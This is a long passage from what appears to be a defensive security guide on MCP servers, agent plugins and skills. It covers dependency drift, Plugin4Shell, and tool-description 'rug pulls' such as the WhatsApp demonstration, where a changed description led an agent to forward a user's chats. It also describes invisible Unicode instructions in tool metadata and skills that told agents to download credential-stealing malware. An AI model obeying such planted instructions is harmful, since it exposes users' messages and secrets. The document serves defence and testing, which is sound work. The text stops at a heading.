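This drift can also spoil a comparison of old and new versions. Suppose a tester builds the baseline and the candidate with uvx on the same afternoon, and both pick up the same faulty cryptography library. The fault appears in both runs, so comparing them does not reveal it. If the tester instead reuses a baseline environment from last month and builds only the candidate, they may blame the update for a difference caused by another package that changed in between.

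### What a rebuild can bring in

Most new releases of a dependency are ordinary maintenance, but a rebuild will install a malicious one too. *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how this happened to an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, which published the account. The code editor Cursor automatically started an MCP server that the company had mostly stopped using. The server depended on litellm without pinning its version, so uvx fetched the newest release, which attackers had uploaded minutes earlier.

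The malicious code ran every time Python started. A bug in it made each copy start another, until the engineer's machine had about 11,000 processes and froze. Without the bug, the theft would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer. FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads of the package in 46 minutes.

With a window that short, the risk depends on how often machines rebuild. If a workstation rebuilds an environment at a random moment about every 48 hours, the chance that it rebuilds during a given 46 minutes (0.77 hours) is 0.77 ÷ 48, or 1.6%. For a company with 100 such workstations, the chance that at least one fetches the bad release is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. This assumes that the machines rebuild independently and that the server accepts the new release as a dependency.

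Narrow version ranges do little to prevent this. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that the attackers it describes published their code as patch releases, the smallest step in a version number, which even a range limited to patches will accept. Stacklok advises MCP server developers to pin their direct dependencies and keep a lock file with the source code. That is good advice for anyone who installs from the source, but Corelight's community server already had a lock file, and it did not affect which versions uvx installed.

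Attackers have also begun to single out MCP users. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through package registries, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

### How common the problem is

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation method would pull dependencies from a public registry, either on every launch or on each installation or image build.

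These three cases differ a good deal in practice. A server that looks for packages at every launch can change from one launch to the next, even within a day. A container image keeps the packages it fetched when it was built, so everyone who runs that image gets the same ones until the next build. Zorz gives only the combined figure of 23, so it is hard to say how many of these servers would drift as the one in the lab did.

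The sample can't show how common the problem is among MCP servers. Corelight did not draw the servers at random, and some came from a lab where the company had already found the problem. Even a random sample of 35 would only place the true share between about 49% and 79%. Corelight reviewed the recommended installations, but some users will install the servers in other ways.

Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one affected server. These administrators happened to speak to a security company, so they may not be typical, but the claim is plausible because an administrator with many servers needs only one affected server to count. The claim also suggests that surveys of version pins, such as the one by Kapner and colleagues, are too optimistic, because they would count a server like Corelight's as pinned.

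Lagermann notified the people responsible for the 23 servers. As a result of the review, one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is completely repackaging its server.

### Freezing five servers

To keep the launcher, uvx, from selecting which versions ran, Corelight pinned each of five servers to a commit and installed it once from a lock file with hashes, so that the installer would reject any package that did not match its hash. It then configured the assistants to start the installed programs directly, without uvx, and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages still matched the list from the day of installation.

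At one rebuild every two days, each server would have had about seven chances to change in that time. The result is expected when nothing downloads packages at start-up, but it confirms that the team had not overlooked another way for packages to change, such as a server that updates itself. A matching list would not reveal an edit to an installed file that left the package's name and version unchanged. Hashing the installed files as well would reveal that.

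### Plugin4Shell: a pinned hash that nobody checked

A hash in a configuration file protects users only if a program compares it with the files that arrive. In September 2026, researchers at AIR, a company that sells security products for agent add-ons, reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used coding agents skipped this comparison when installing plugins: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

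A plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to a commit that somebody has reviewed. The agents asked Git for that commit but did not confirm that they had received it. Git looks things up by name as well as by hash, so a person who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent would then install the attacker's code and report a clean installation at the pinned commit. A single check after the download fixes this by stopping the installation if the code does not match the pin.

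The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. A dishonest author already has it, and others can get it by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over the project. The attack can work even if the marketplace's review is sound, because the substitution happens later, on the user's machine. A tester who downloaded the pinned commit directly might therefore read harmless code while the company's agents installed something else.

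| Agent | Vendor's response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | – |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a program it is retiring | None planned |

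The dates come from *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article by the technology site Digital Matters, which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September. AIR sells a product and says that customers using it were not affected. But OpenAI's changelog lists a change to verify the commits of Git plugins, which is good support for the main finding. GitHub does not account for the problem in its documentation, where it recommends commit pins as immune to later changes to branches and tags.

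The fix in Claude Code was easy to miss. Digital Matters found that the release notes for version 2.1.179 listed nine items, such as fixes for dropped connections and scrolling, but didn't mention the pin check. A company that read the notes to decide whether to update its agents would have seen no urgent reason to. As of 18 September, the flaw also had no CVE number, which public databases use to identify vulnerabilities, so a scanner that relied on those numbers would not have flagged the old versions.

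Even a pin with this flaw is better than none. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins that have neither a version pin nor a hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. An attacker who controls the repository can therefore change what users install without having to get around a pin.

### What to record with a test result

Corelight's server changed even though its pin stayed the same, and a plugin affected by Plugin4Shell would have reported a commit that it did not contain. A tester therefore has to record what was installed as well as what the configuration specified, and compare the installed copy with the live one.

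| Record | How to check the live copy | What a mismatch can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Commit of the server or plugin | Ask Git which commit the installed files belong to | The installer fetched other code |
| Hash of every package | Compare the installed packages with the lock file | The launcher chose dependencies afresh |
| Tool definitions | Request them from the running server and hash the answer | The model sees different descriptions or inputs |
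| Configuration | Compare start command, settings, permissions and the agent's other tools | A read-only setting is missing |
| Model version | Compare the exact identifier, including any date | The agent may choose tools differently |

Tool definitions need their own record even when the code matches, because a server can build them at startup and may return different ones to different accounts. The account used to request them should therefore have the same rights in testing and in production. The recorded configuration should include the names of the secrets the server receives, but never their values.

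The record should include the model because Faghih and colleagues found that the same tool definition can affect two models differently. If the company changes its agent's model, the package hashes still match, but the results of the agent tasks no longer apply. The code review's findings still apply, so the company doesn't have to repeat the review.

Hashes can differ for legitimate reasons. Many Python packages come in separate builds for Linux, Windows and macOS, and a lock file can list a hash for each. A server tested in a Linux container and installed on a Mac may have the right versions but contain different files, which the tester never ran. The surest way to avoid this is to test the kind of copy that people will use, then give them that same copy instead of having each machine install its own. With a container, this means identifying the finished image by its digest, a hash of the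 whole image, because pinning the source commit, as Docker's catalogue does, is not enough.

A short script can make the comparison each time the server starts. If the packages differ, the script should not start a server that can change the firewall, but a warning may be enough for one that reads public weather data. These checks don't fully work for a remote server, because its users can't see its commit or packages.

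### The cost of standing still

Freezing a server also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. The copy was out of date from the start because a lock file keeps the versions that were current when someone last updated it. Old packages aren't necessarily vulnerable, and Zorz doesn't say how many of the 40 had known flaws, but the drift that Corelight set out to stop had probably brought in some fixes.

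The argument for updating promptly is that once a project announces a fix, attackers can study it and look for people who have not installed it, whereas few new releases are malicious. The worst case is a pinned server with no maintainer. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install deprecated servers they know from their training data, and that nobody is patching the high-severity flaws in them. A lock file would leave those flaws in place. Stacklok tells users to keep servers up to date and to prefer ones that are actively maintained.

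Those who favour freezing package versions can point to the litellm release, which reached a developer within minutes, before anyone could have tested it. They can also argue that a flaw in a package matters only if the server uses the affected part, which the company can check. If a company lets its package versions change on their own, it has no test result for what it is running and no exact copy to restore if something breaks.

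Much of the disagreement goes away if the company bases the wait before installing an update on what the update repairs. Hijacked releases are often live for only minutes or hours, so waiting several days avoids most of them and does little harm when the update is routine. A repair for a serious, publicly known flaw should not wait that long. Waiting can also fail. The public warning about postmark-mcp came eight days after the malicious version, so a one-week delay would have ended a day before the warning.

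When Zorz asked how often to renew a lock file, Lagermann recommended following the maintainers' advice. The servers he maintains get a vulnerability review every night. If it finds something, he updates the server the next morning and publishes a change log. A company that relies on other people's servers can copy this by comparing its lock files each night with a public vulnerability database, though this check would have missed Plugin4Shell, which had no entry.

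An overnight update leaves a few hours for testing, which is enough to run a set of agent tasks but hardly enough to read the changes in 40 packages. It helps to replace only the vulnerable package and whatever the fix requires, and to leave the rest of the lock file unchanged. If a task then fails, the tester has only one or two possible causes to check. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, recommends a new review before anyone changes a pinned version, and an update this small makes that review realistic even at short notice.

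Packages without known flaws would never get an update under the nightly rule. They would fall further behind until one needed an urgent fix, which might exist only for a much newer version that no longer works with the others. A company that freezes its servers therefore also needs to build a complete new lock file regularly, perhaps monthly, and run the same tests on it as on any other candidate.

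## Servers and skills that change after approval

A lock file can keep a server's packages the same between launches, but unchanged code can still produce different tool definitions. A remote provider can also replace the code. Either results in a post-approval change, meaning that the tool's definition or behaviour is no longer what the user or organisation approved.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

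*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that builds security tools for agents, describes an early demonstration of a malicious change. The researchers connected an agent to an ordinary MCP server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second MCP server of their own. The second server offered a tool called get_fact_of_the_day, with the description "Get a random fact of the day." A user who checked that description at installation would have found nothing wrong with it.

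The second time the server started, it returned a different description of its fact tool. The new description included instructions to send every WhatsApp message to a number the researchers had chosen, with the user's recent chats attached. The agent followed these instructions without ever calling the fact tool, and sent the chats through WhatsApp, which it was supposed to contact anyway. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack needed only the description.

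The agent's client, Cursor, asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation showed a bare phone number and what looked like the single word "Hi". The stolen chats were in the same field, too far to the right to see without scrolling.

A test before approval would normally have covered only the first launch. Starting the server twice and comparing the descriptions would have exposed this particular attack, but only if the tester did not reset the environment in between. The server needs a stored record to detect that it has run before. If that record is on the tester's machine, a reset erases it, and the server treats every launch as the first. A fair comparison of two versions still requires resets, so the tester needs a separate series of launches without them.

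Even that series would miss a trigger that comes later. Invariant Labs notes that the same design could limit an attack to a short period or a particular group of users.

### When there is no release to test

Someone who reads a local server's files can at least find a condition such as "second launch". Users of a remote server can't read its files or hold back a new version. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes the same kind of attack using a remote server, whose operator only has to change the response to a request for the tool list. *MCP-38* adds that a client trusts a server based only on its web address or local path, and neither has to change when the tools do.

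This also leaves the tester without a baseline, because once the provider replaces the old version, nobody else can run it. The company therefore has to save the complete tool definitions, along with the calls and results from its representative task set, for later comparison.

The July 2026 revision of the specification restricts changes to the tool list a little. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the list may no longer vary between connections. A Model Context Protocol draft of the revision also ruled out changes as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. But the list may still change over time, so the operator of a server like the one in the demonstration could say that its list had simply changed over time.

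### What a 30-second comparison can find

In July 2026, the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla checked live servers for silent changes as part of the scan in *Exposed by Design*. The scanner requested each server's tool list, then requested it again after 30 seconds or after calling one of the tools. It recorded a finding if the lists differed and the server had not sent a change notice. Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and ran the full set of tests on 414 of them.

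The results list 47 servers (11%) under "tool poisoning", a category that combines servers that changed without notice with other problems, such as hidden instructions in descriptions. The results do not count the servers that changed without notice separately, so the number could be anything from 0 to 47.

The scanner compared each tool's name and a hash of its input schema. If it compared nothing else, it would have missed the WhatsApp attack even when run at the right moment, because that attack changed only the tool's description.

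The short interval is a bigger limitation. Suppose that all 414 servers changed their tools once a month, each at a random moment. A month of 30 days has 2,592,000 seconds, so the expected number of changes within the 30-second windows would be

414 × 30 ÷ 2,592,000 ≈ 0.005.

The scan would have had about a 0.5% chance of catching at least one of them. A comparison this short can find servers that change in response to a connection or a call, but it is almost useless for detecting changes that happen a week later, after a restart, or only for certain customers.

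Longer comparisons of public servers are also difficult because many servers become unreachable. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. The other 271 could have provided a three-day comparison, but they might differ from the missing servers, some of which were probably temporary test deployments or programs on developers' laptops.

### Text that the approval screen does not show

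Asking the user to approve every new definition helps only if the user can see all of it. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, examined cases where the user cannot. A client displays the definition on an approval screen and separately passes it to the model. Some valid Unicode characters are invisible on the screen but still reach the model, so a user might see only "Formats code neatly." in a description that also contains an instruction to the model.

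Rashidi built a client and a malicious server and tried eight ways of passing an attacker's text to a model, using tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names and error messages. All eight delivered the text, and four got past a simple keyword filter. Only the method that used invisible characters also got past a simulated human review, in which a program removed whatever a screen would not display. The protocol did not require a new approval for any of the eight, including one that replaced the description of a tool the user had already approved.

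The results were the same with three Python libraries for building servers, so a fault in one library probably does not explain them. They do not show how often such an attack would succeed, because Rashidi did not measure whether models obey the hidden text. He also did not audit any commercial client, though he knew of no major client that makes these characters visible.

Testers should therefore compare the raw bytes of the old and new definitions, not their appearance on a screen. Two descriptions that look identical will differ in their bytes if only one contains hidden text. This doesn't help if the text was already there at the first approval, so testers should also check new tools with a program that lists every invisible character. An ordinary English description rarely needs any. Rashidi recommends that clients handle these characters themselves, either by showing a placeholder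 for them or by refusing the definition.

### Skills that became malicious after people had installed them

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documented a real attack that followed the same pattern. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, found that somebody had copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which soon appeared on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the software company Vercel.

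| Date in 2026 | What happened | State of the skill files |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied the repository | Harmless |
| 5 July | skills.sh showed the first installs | Harmless |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the server program in the same repository | Harmless |
| 11 July | The attacker put a new setup guide in seven places, telling agents to download and run a program | Malicious |
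| 30 July | The attacker made the malware start automatically when someone installed the copied Paperclip program | Malicious |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories, within 12 hours of Zenity's report | – |

The downloaded program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

The skill files were harmless between 5 and 10 July, so a review of them then would have found nothing malicious, although checking the publisher's name might have exposed the copy. A test after 11 July could also have missed the attack, because the malicious command was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it had to install or start Paperclip. A tester who had already set up Paperclip in the test environment might never have triggered the command.

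Comparing every file in the old and new packages would have revealed the setup guide, but not the program it downloaded, which the attacker could replace at any time. Between 6 and 10 July, comparing only the skill files would have shown no difference, even though malicious code was already elsewhere in the repository.

Zenity reports more than 1.7 million installs by 2 August, the sum of the counters that skills.sh displayed for the related skills. The counters record installs, not people, so someone who installed several of the skills, or the same skill on several machines, counts more than once. Several counters stood near 300,000, about a sixth of the total, so the total may largely reflect people installing about six skills together.

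The sum also includes installs from before 11 July. Installing a skill was not enough to run the malware, because the agent first had to follow the setup instructions. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were.

The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI in July. One was detected in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed available for 22 days after they became malicious. One likely reason is that a package arrives on PyPI as a new release, which scanners can examine at once, while the attacker changed the skills by editing a repository behind listings that had already gained installs.

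### What the specification and the clients do

The current specification does not require a client to ask for approval again when a definition changes. It provides change notices, but Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes them as marking the client's stored tool list out of date so that the client fetches a new one. The server may also change its tools before the client's stored list expires.

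Earlier versions of the MCP specification give advice on user consent only for tool calls. Anthropic's June 2025 version says a person should be able to refuse a tool call. The November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) says clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show them the tool's inputs. Cursor did both in the WhatsApp demonstration, but the user could still miss the attack.

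Many clients do not act on notices that a server's tools have changed. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (March 2026), written by a server operator, reported that most clients had not implemented these notices and that Claude Code had no handler for them. In *MCP*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes a test in which a server added a tool during a session and sent the notice, but the tool remained unavailable until the session restarted. The user reports the same behaviour in Claude Code.

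Ignoring the notice delays malicious descriptions as well as useful ones. But it offers no protection after a restart, which is when the server in the WhatsApp demonstration changed its description.

Invariant Labs found in 2025 that clients did not tell users when a tool's description had changed. Schneider cites 2025 research by Elastic Security Labs that found most clients did not ask for approval again. Clients change quickly, so a company should test its own. It can approve a harmless server, reword one tool's description, restart the client and see whether a prompt appears.

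### What each defence covers

Companies can compare hashes of definitions, require signed versions, run a tested copy themselves or repeat their tests after release. These defences cover different changes:

| What changes | Hash and new approval | Signed versions | Self-hosting a tested copy | Repeated testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool definition | Detects it | Detects it | Prevents it, unless the tested code makes the change itself | Detects it at the next test |
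| The code behind the same definition | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents it | Detects it if a task triggers it |
| An outside service that the tool uses | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if a task triggers it |

**Hashing definitions.** The client stores a hash of each approved tool definition and compares it with a new hash whenever it fetches the server's tool list. If the hashes differ, the client blocks the tool until someone approves the new definition. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

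The hash has to cover everything the model receives, including the descriptions of individual inputs and their default values. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, jkelly-dev1 found that hashing only what the approval screen displayed caught one of eight changes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a hash of each tool's description and schema, and compares current schemas with a stored baseline.

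A proposed addition to MCP, SEP-1766, would make servers publish a hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from a project that had already built similar checks, records that the proposal was still open on 1 May. The proposal does not appear in the July revision's list of changes. Clients would still have to keep the old hash for comparison, because a dishonest server can publish a correct hash of its new, malicious description.

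The main drawback is frequent prompts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* says that most alerts come from ordinary updates. When a maintainer rewords three descriptions in a new release, the hashes change just as they would in an attack. The article recommends separate handling for changes that coincide with a version update, without suppressing the alerts. That works for local packages, but a remote server may have no version number to match against the change. Users who get a prompt for every punctuation fix will probably start approving them without reading, so it makes sense to send the prompts to one reviewer who sees the exact differences.

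A matching hash does not verify the code behind the definition or show that the definition was accurate to begin with. MCProspero cites a study of 10,240 servers in which about 13% had significant mismatches between description and code.

**Signed versions.** *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface for MCP. The provider signs each tool definition, which includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, then compares the definition with the one the user approved. The user must approve the tool again if the version is newer or if the content has changed under the same version number. If the server presents an older version than the approved one, the client allows or rejects it according to its policy.

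A signature also helps identify who made a change. An attacker who takes over a server's web address but not its signing key cannot sign a new description. Signatures could also help with the 370 servers that moved to a different host in Kraishan's registry census, because a definition signed with the old key would suggest a genuine migration. They would help less against the Paperclip copy, because the attacker could have signed its definitions with a new key, and a client would have needed to know which key belonged to the real Paperclip. Rashidi adds that a properly signed definition can still contain invisible text.

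An example from Bhatt and colleagues also shows the limits of their proposal, ETDI. A tool called Daily Wallpaper has permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads it. The tool's name, version and definition stay the same, so under ETDI the signature would still be valid and the hash would match, and the client would not ask the user anything.

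To detect changes behind the definition, the proposal includes an optional hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. The hash would reveal a new type of request. But the wallpaper tool could search the documents without any change to its contract, and the provider supplies that hash too. ETDI also requires a new version for any change in functionality, but a client can't check whether a provider has complied.

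MCP has not adopted ETDI. Sharif has submitted an Internet-Draft proposing another scheme with signed and pinned definitions. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force for discussion. Sharif's was revised in August 2026 but is still a proposal, not a standard.

**Self-hosting.** A company that runs its own copy of a server decides when the code changes. With a lock file and a recorded image, it can keep using exactly what it tested, which makes self-hosting the strongest of the four defences against changed code. Self-hosting is possible only if the provider publishes the server's code and allows others to run it. The company also has to install security fixes itself.

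The copy may still depend on things the company doesn't control. A self-hosted server for a payment provider has to send its requests to that provider, whose service can change. A saved copy of the malicious Paperclip skills would still have contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker. Before approving a skill, a reviewer should therefore check whether it tells agents to fetch code or further instructions, and either save a tested copy of that material or block the address. Even if self-hosted code stays the same, it can contain a hidden condition that changes its behavior, for example at the second launch.

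**Repeated testing.** Of these defences, only rerunning the task set can reveal that a remote server's behaviour has changed under an unchanged definition. The tester compares the new results with those saved at approval. Comparing definitions is quick enough to do at every connection, while a full set of agent tasks might run once a day for a server that can send email or make payments, and less often for one that can do little harm.

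The interval between tests determines how long a bad change can go unnoticed. If the tests run every 24 hours and the provider makes a lasting change at a random moment, live agents will use the changed server for an average of 12 hours before the next test. A change that lasts only an hour has about a 4% chance (1 in 24) of overlapping with a short daily test. Tests are harder for an attacker to avoid if they run at irregular times or from an account whose name does not identify it as a test account.

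Public services can do some of this work for skills. Zenity (2026) launched a free service, AI Total, in August. It has a live agent run each submitted skill in a sandbox containing fake credentials and files, and it records the agent's actions, the files it opens and the sites it contacts. Zenity also reported another malicious skill that gained more than 250,000 installs over several months before anyone detected it. A verdict from such a service applies to the files submitted that day, so a company should store their hashes with the verdict and resubmit the skill whenever the files change. A skill that downloads anything while it runs needs regular retesting even when its own files stay the same.

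## The tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026: detection, withdrawal and rollback

On 29 October 2026, some developers who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the code editor Cursor may have received a backdoor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, a tampered copy was available in Cursor's own extension marketplace from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. It had Anthropic's usual extension name and the version number 2.1.313. Cursor updated the notice the next day. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds version 2.1.312 and limits the problem to the Windows and macOS builds.

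At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day and may have received a bad copy, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November. Nobody has published a count of the machines that ran the code.

The first reports were wrong about where the tampered copy came from. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) traced it to Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Hall (2026), whose company Phorion sells security software for Macs and had detected the backdoor, described a compromise of the official extension in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. Two weeks later, Cursor reported that Open VSX had never hosted the malware. Microsoft said that its own marketplace and the npm package were also unaffected, as Rojas reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks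 AI credential* (2026). A company that acted on the first reports may have withdrawn some genuine copies, but that is less harmful than leaving a tampered one in place.

### How the attacker reached the marketplace

The attack began at Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions, one discovered on 6 October and another that started on 23 October at a cloud provider. Cursor does not say which one exposed the access key it had issued to Fireworks.

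That key opened a read-only store of agent traces, which are records of coding agents' sessions. A few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. With these the attacker reached some of the online services that Cursor's staff used, and found more credentials there. One of them gave access to the marketplace's cache, the store of ready copies that Cursor's servers hand out. (Testers' logs are records of agent sessions too, so they need the same cleaning before anyone shares them.)

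The attacker put the altered copies straight into the cache, so no review at Open VSX could have caught them. Pinning a version would not have helped either, because an editor set to install exactly 2.1.312 could have received a tampered 2.1.312.

Cursor lists its discovery of the intrusion before the publication of the extension, which suggests that staff were already revoking credentials when the attacker used one to publish it. Cursor gives no date for the discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long afterwards that credential stayed valid.

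### What a trial run would have shown

The attacker had added 66 lines at the top of the extension's main file, extension.js, and OpenSourceMalware found no other difference from the normal package. The lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. They added the attacker's key to the file that lists who may log in to the computer over SSH. They also created a start-up entry and opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection through which the attacker's server could send traffic to the computer. About 1.5 seconds after loading, they began sending a description of the machine to that server.

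From the two published analyses, a tester using a standard macOS account could have expected this:

| What the tester compares | Genuine extension | Tampered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Succeed | Succeed |
| Hosts contacted | The usual ones | Also two services that report a machine's public address, and an unknown server |
| List of SSH keys | Unchanged | One new key, labelled svc-telemetry |
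| Start-up entries | Unchanged | A new one, named to look like part of macOS |
| Remote login | Off | Still off |
| Attempts to turn remote login on | None | None |

The second, third and fourth rows would each have been reason enough to reject the update. The attack was easy to catch by running the update, because it didn't wait for a particular date, user or task. However, the tester had to look outside the project folder, because the new files were in the user's home directory.

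The code connected to its server by IP address, so a log of contacted hosts based on DNS lookups would have shown only the two legitimate address services. A firewall log would have shown the server repeatedly, because a background script retried the tunnel about once a minute.

A decoy password in an environment variable would probably have raised no alarm. The code looked for variables with words such as KEY or TOKEN in their names and sent the names of up to 40 of them, but never the values. A monitor searching outgoing traffic for the decoy's value would therefore have found nothing. A distinctive decoy name would have appeared in the report, which the code sent unencrypted.

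The last row is odder. Hall found that a restricted account on a Mac produces no attempt to turn on remote login, rather than the refused attempt one would expect for a step that requires administrator rights. The code first checks whether remote login is off. For a standard user, macOS returns an error message instead of the setting, and because that message does not contain the word "Off", the code skips the next step. On Windows, the code fails because of a different bug: it passes its commands to a program that Windows normally does not have.

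A tester could have seen the missing step by repeating the run on a disposable virtual machine with Cursor started as administrator. Cursor reasons that the attacker could not have logged in through the tunnel if this step failed. Hall points out an exception, which is that the backdoor needed no administrator rights on a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. A tester using a freshly installed Mac would have underestimated the danger.

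The choice of operating system for testing mattered more than the choice of account. Editors download a separate build of the extension for each system, and Cursor's notices list altered packages only for Windows and for Macs with Apple chips. Test environments are very often Linux containers. A tester using one would probably have received a clean build and approved version 2.1.313, allowing the office's Macs to install the altered package.

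Approving a version number also doesn't protect anyone if the tester's copy came from the cache before 2:27 that morning, because users who installed the same version at nine could have received different code. Keeping the tested file and installing from it avoids both problems.

The extension could also have been checked without running it, by comparing Cursor's copy of 2.1.313 with Open VSX's copy of the same version and build. That comparison should have shown 66 extra lines and no other differences. Comparing 2.1.313 with the previous release would have been tedious, because the main file is minified (condensed by a program into a form people can hardly read) and much of it can change between releases.

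### Why reinstalling the old version was not enough

Uninstalling the extension deletes its folder but leaves the attacker's SSH key in the list of permitted keys. The start-up entry also remains and continues to run a script that the extension wrote outside that folder. A developer who removed 2.1.313 and installed an older version would still have had a working backdoor on their machine.

The older version could also have been tampered with. The first notice named only 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. A company that read it and went back to a copy of 2.1.312 downloaded that same morning might have installed the second tampered package.

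Searching for bad files by hash was unreliable for the same reason. The updated notice lists four altered packages, two for each version. The first notice had included only one of their hashes, under the other version number. Someone who searched for the published hashes on 29 October and found none could still have had any of the other three packages. Both notices gave the same server address and SSH key label, so searching for these traces of what the code did would have worked from the first day.

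### What Cursor did

Cursor removed the malicious version and closed the whole extension marketplace while it checked the other extensions. It found them authentic, changed its keys, rebuilt the marketplace and reopened it. It also persuaded the cloud provider hosting the attacker's server to take it offline. The shutdown cut the tunnels on every infected machine at once, including those whose owners never read the notice. It did not remove the SSH key, so the attacker could still use that key against any machine reachable another way.

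On 30 October, Cursor began notifying affected users and their administrators in the editor and by email. Where the attacker had obtained customers' credentials, Cursor sent the administrators a list of keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke them. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it.

The notice came with clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows. They remove the extension, the start-up entries, the running tunnels and the SSH key, and report failure if anything remains, so an administrator can run them on hundreds of machines and look only at the ones that failed. Cursor also provided a one-line check that searches for the key's label and, if it finds none, prints that the machine is not affected. That result can be wrong because the malicious code ignored most of its own errors, so on a machine where it could not write the key, it could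 still have installed the start-up entry and sent its report. Hall recommends searching for the key's fingerprint instead, since anyone can change a label.

Cursor replaced every credential in use in its own systems, even without evidence of exposure, and redeployed its production services. Where possible, it also limited credentials to certain networks so that a stolen one wouldn't work elsewhere. If this limit had been in place in October, the credential for the cache might not have worked from the attacker's machine.

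### A rollback procedure

A company that uses such tools has a smaller job than Cursor had, but it must do most of it before anything goes wrong. For each tool, the company should keep its own copy of the last approved package, since the marketplace may have closed or may supply a different file under the same version number. It should also keep the package's hash and lock file, the tool definitions, the settings, and a list of the start-up entries and SSH keys on a clean machine. It should store all of this where the tool cannot write.

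The company also decides in advance what will trigger a rollback and who may order one. It should stop the tool immediately if it finds a new destination, a new start-up entry or a withdrawal notice from the vendor, before looking for an explanation. For declining quality, the trigger has to be a number, or people will argue about whether to roll back while the agent keeps making mistakes.

Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and the rule is to roll back after 11 or more failures in a batch of 50 live tasks. If the success rate hasn't changed, the rule gives a false alarm in about 1% of batches. If the rate has fallen to 70%, the rule triggers in about 92% of them. Over ten batches, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 9%. That is tolerable if rolling back takes ten minutes, but annoying if it takes a day.

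When a trigger fires, the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the tool and pause the agents that use it. Automatic updates go off as well, because an updater may otherwise reinstall the bad version as soon as somebody removes it.
2. Disconnect the affected machines from the network and save a copy of their logs and files. The clean-up will destroy evidence of what the tool did.
3. Revoke, from a different and trusted machine, every credential that the tool could reach. Revocation also works on machines that nobody has found yet. With postmark-mcp, cancelling the Postmark token would have stopped the blind copies from every forgotten installation that used it.
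4. Clean up. Testers compare each machine with the saved list of keys and start-up entries. If the tool ran with administrator rights, or an intruder may have logged in, rebuilding the machine is safer than searching it.
5. Restore the approved package, its dependencies and its settings, and check the hashes.
6. Rerun the representative task set and the comparison of hosts and files, using a test identity.
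7. Issue new credentials and restart the agents. Calls that were waiting need fresh approval.

New credentials come last because a backdoor still on the machine would expose them to the thief. Cursor likewise tells users to replace their credentials from a trusted system, and warns that the thief may have read passwords through the backdoor, even though the first report contained only the passwords' names.

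If an update is faulty but not malicious, a company can skip steps 2 and 3 and most of step 4. It should be fairly sure of the diagnosis first, because a bug in an attacker's code can also cause a crash, as it did with the litellm package that froze an engineer's machine.

A vendor also can't restore the old version on its users' machines directly, and editors normally update only to higher version numbers. Vendors therefore usually republish the old, sound code under a higher number.

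### What rollback cannot undo

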